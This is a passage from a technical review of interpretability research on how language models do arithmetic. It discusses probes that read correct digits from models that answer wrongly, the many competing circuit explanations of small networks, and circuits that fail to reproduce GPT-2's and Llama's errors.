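Both algorithms produce the same digits and the same mistakes. The probe results somewhat support the first, since the probes find the column sum and the carry separately, but a transformer can represent both without using them as that algorithm does. Replacing only the carry before the transformer combines it with the column sum would be a better test, because the second algorithm has no carry to replace.

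The shortage of mistakes between 9 and 0 is similarly ambiguous. The researchers attribute it to the distance between those two clusters, but a correct first digit may prevent such mistakes however the clusters are arranged. For example, a model that has correctly started an answer with 3 but estimates the total at slightly over 400 would naturally write 9 next, because the 390s are the closest numbers still available.

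### Reading the right answer from a model that is wrong

The probe for the correct digit scored 94.9 percent in Qwen3-4B, but this is hard to interpret because the model's own digit is usually correct. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) avoided this problem with a balanced set of right and wrong answers. The paper studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on sums of two three-digit numbers. The model got about 1 percent of 319,972 sums wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these 3,329 errors.

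From these results they built a set of 800 sums and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign. In the last layers, the better probes decoded the hundreds digit the model was about to write with about 92 percent accuracy. Separate probes decoded the correct digit with over 90 percent accuracy. A probe that could only identify the model's choice would have given the correct digit about half the time, so the hidden state must contain more than that choice.

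The probes might also do the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues checked this and found that probes at layer 5 could already read each digit of the two numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, although the correct answer became readable only in much later layers. They conclude that the probes refine "partial, noisy information about the result" and do not necessarily find a clean copy of the answer. For example, the later layers might contain a column sum and an uncertain carry, which a probe could combine more easily than the original digits.

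Another explanation is that the sums were balanced between right and wrong answers, but not by difficulty. Randomly chosen correct answers mostly come from easy sums, while errors tend to occur when the model scores two digits almost equally. A probe could therefore do well by choosing the model's top-scoring digit when its lead is large and the runner-up when the lead is small. Including correct answers with equally small leads would show whether the probe relies on more than the size of the lead.

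The same issue affects their error detectors, which predicted with over 90 percent accuracy whether the model's hundreds digit was right. Without further training, the detectors were about 85 percent accurate on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When a detector flagged a step, Sun and colleagues told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it try again. This corrected 11.8 percent of the 178 errors the detector had found. In *The Shape of Addition*, a similar prompt corrected less than 0.1 percent of Qwen3-4B's errors.

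Sun and colleagues saw the digits form a ring in the principal components of layer 25, while the digit clusters in Qwen3-4B formed a chain with 0 and 9 far apart. The hundreds digits in Gemma's sums ran only from 2 to 9, so they had no step from 9 to 0 to close a ring. An ordered line of digits can also look like an arch in a PCA plot, so the two shapes may be more similar than they appear.

### Many explanations for one small network

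Combining hidden states with errors rules out more explanations than either does alone. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether this could ever leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to test nearly every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and then combine the results.

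One of the two methods of searching for explanations was to find circuits, parts of the network that do the task by themselves, and then work out what their neurons compute. This search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in about 536 ways.

The other approach was to start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network. A match counted only if swapping these values between runs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed this test, with 159 perfect matches in total. Researchers use this kind of intervention as strong evidence that a model computes a carry or uses the Clock algorithm, but here it supported incompatible explanations of the same network.

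When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one in the algorithm-first search.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random variations added to them, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. Training a network to compute up to four logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations. Addition provides many more tests, because a proposed carry has to predict the right change for every combination of digits, so these totals can't be assumed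 to apply to it. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a single explanation is always necessary, since several may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a model.

A small pilot study suggests that the problem also occurs in pretrained models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Replacing the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on a question about the main character usually changed the answer to Simba.

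Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across the three models, the full group changed the answers to 28 questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. This was more common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer. A small change can also alter the answer in close carries, so an intervention that corrects one may reveal little about where the model computes the carry.

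### Circuits that do not make the model's mistakes

An explanation that accounts for a model's correct answers should also account for its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits meet this standard, using circuits from earlier research and new ones found with existing automated methods. They ablated everything outside each circuit and checked whether the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, scoring agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

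Their main task was about language. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the next word should be "Sara". GPT-2-small chose the right name in 99.1 percent of 100,000 such sentences. They tested four circuits, one built by hand and three found automatically, by replacing everything outside each circuit with average values. The circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors.

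There were only two names to choose from, so a circuit that did not repeat the model's error gave the right answer, and the circuits did better than the model on the sentences it got wrong. An account of addition as schoolbook carrying also fails to reproduce the model's error if it predicts 402 for 147 + 255 when the model writes 302.

Errors tend to be close calls, and even a slightly inaccurate circuit might reverse a close call. But when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that were equally close calls, the gap remained for all four circuits. It shrank considerably in several of their tests on science questions.

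Zhang and colleagues then restored parts of the model that the hand-built circuit had left out. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit matched from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new sentences, while the match on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored parts carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced it with information from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. An object such as a bone should not affect the choice of who receives it, but such influences caused some of the errors. The noise in a carry estimate could have similar causes.

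The only arithmetic task in their main results was subtraction with answers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B, which treats each of these numbers as one token, got 944 of 1,000 test problems right. The circuits' scores, averaged over different circuit sizes with most weight on the large ones, were within 0.4 percent of the model's. The gap for science questions was 4 to 16 percent.

This close match in average scores is weak evidence about the 56 errors. With so few cases, the share of errors that a circuit reproduces has a statistical uncertainty of up to ±13 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues could pair only 20 of the 56 errors with correct answers where the model's choice was equally close. They left out addition because the test set contained only seven addition errors.

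Longer sums would provide far more errors, since Qwen3-4B got 72 percent of its three-number additions wrong. A proposed circuit for carrying would then have to produce the same wrong digits as the full model on the same sums, a stricter test than matching the model's error rate near whole numbers.
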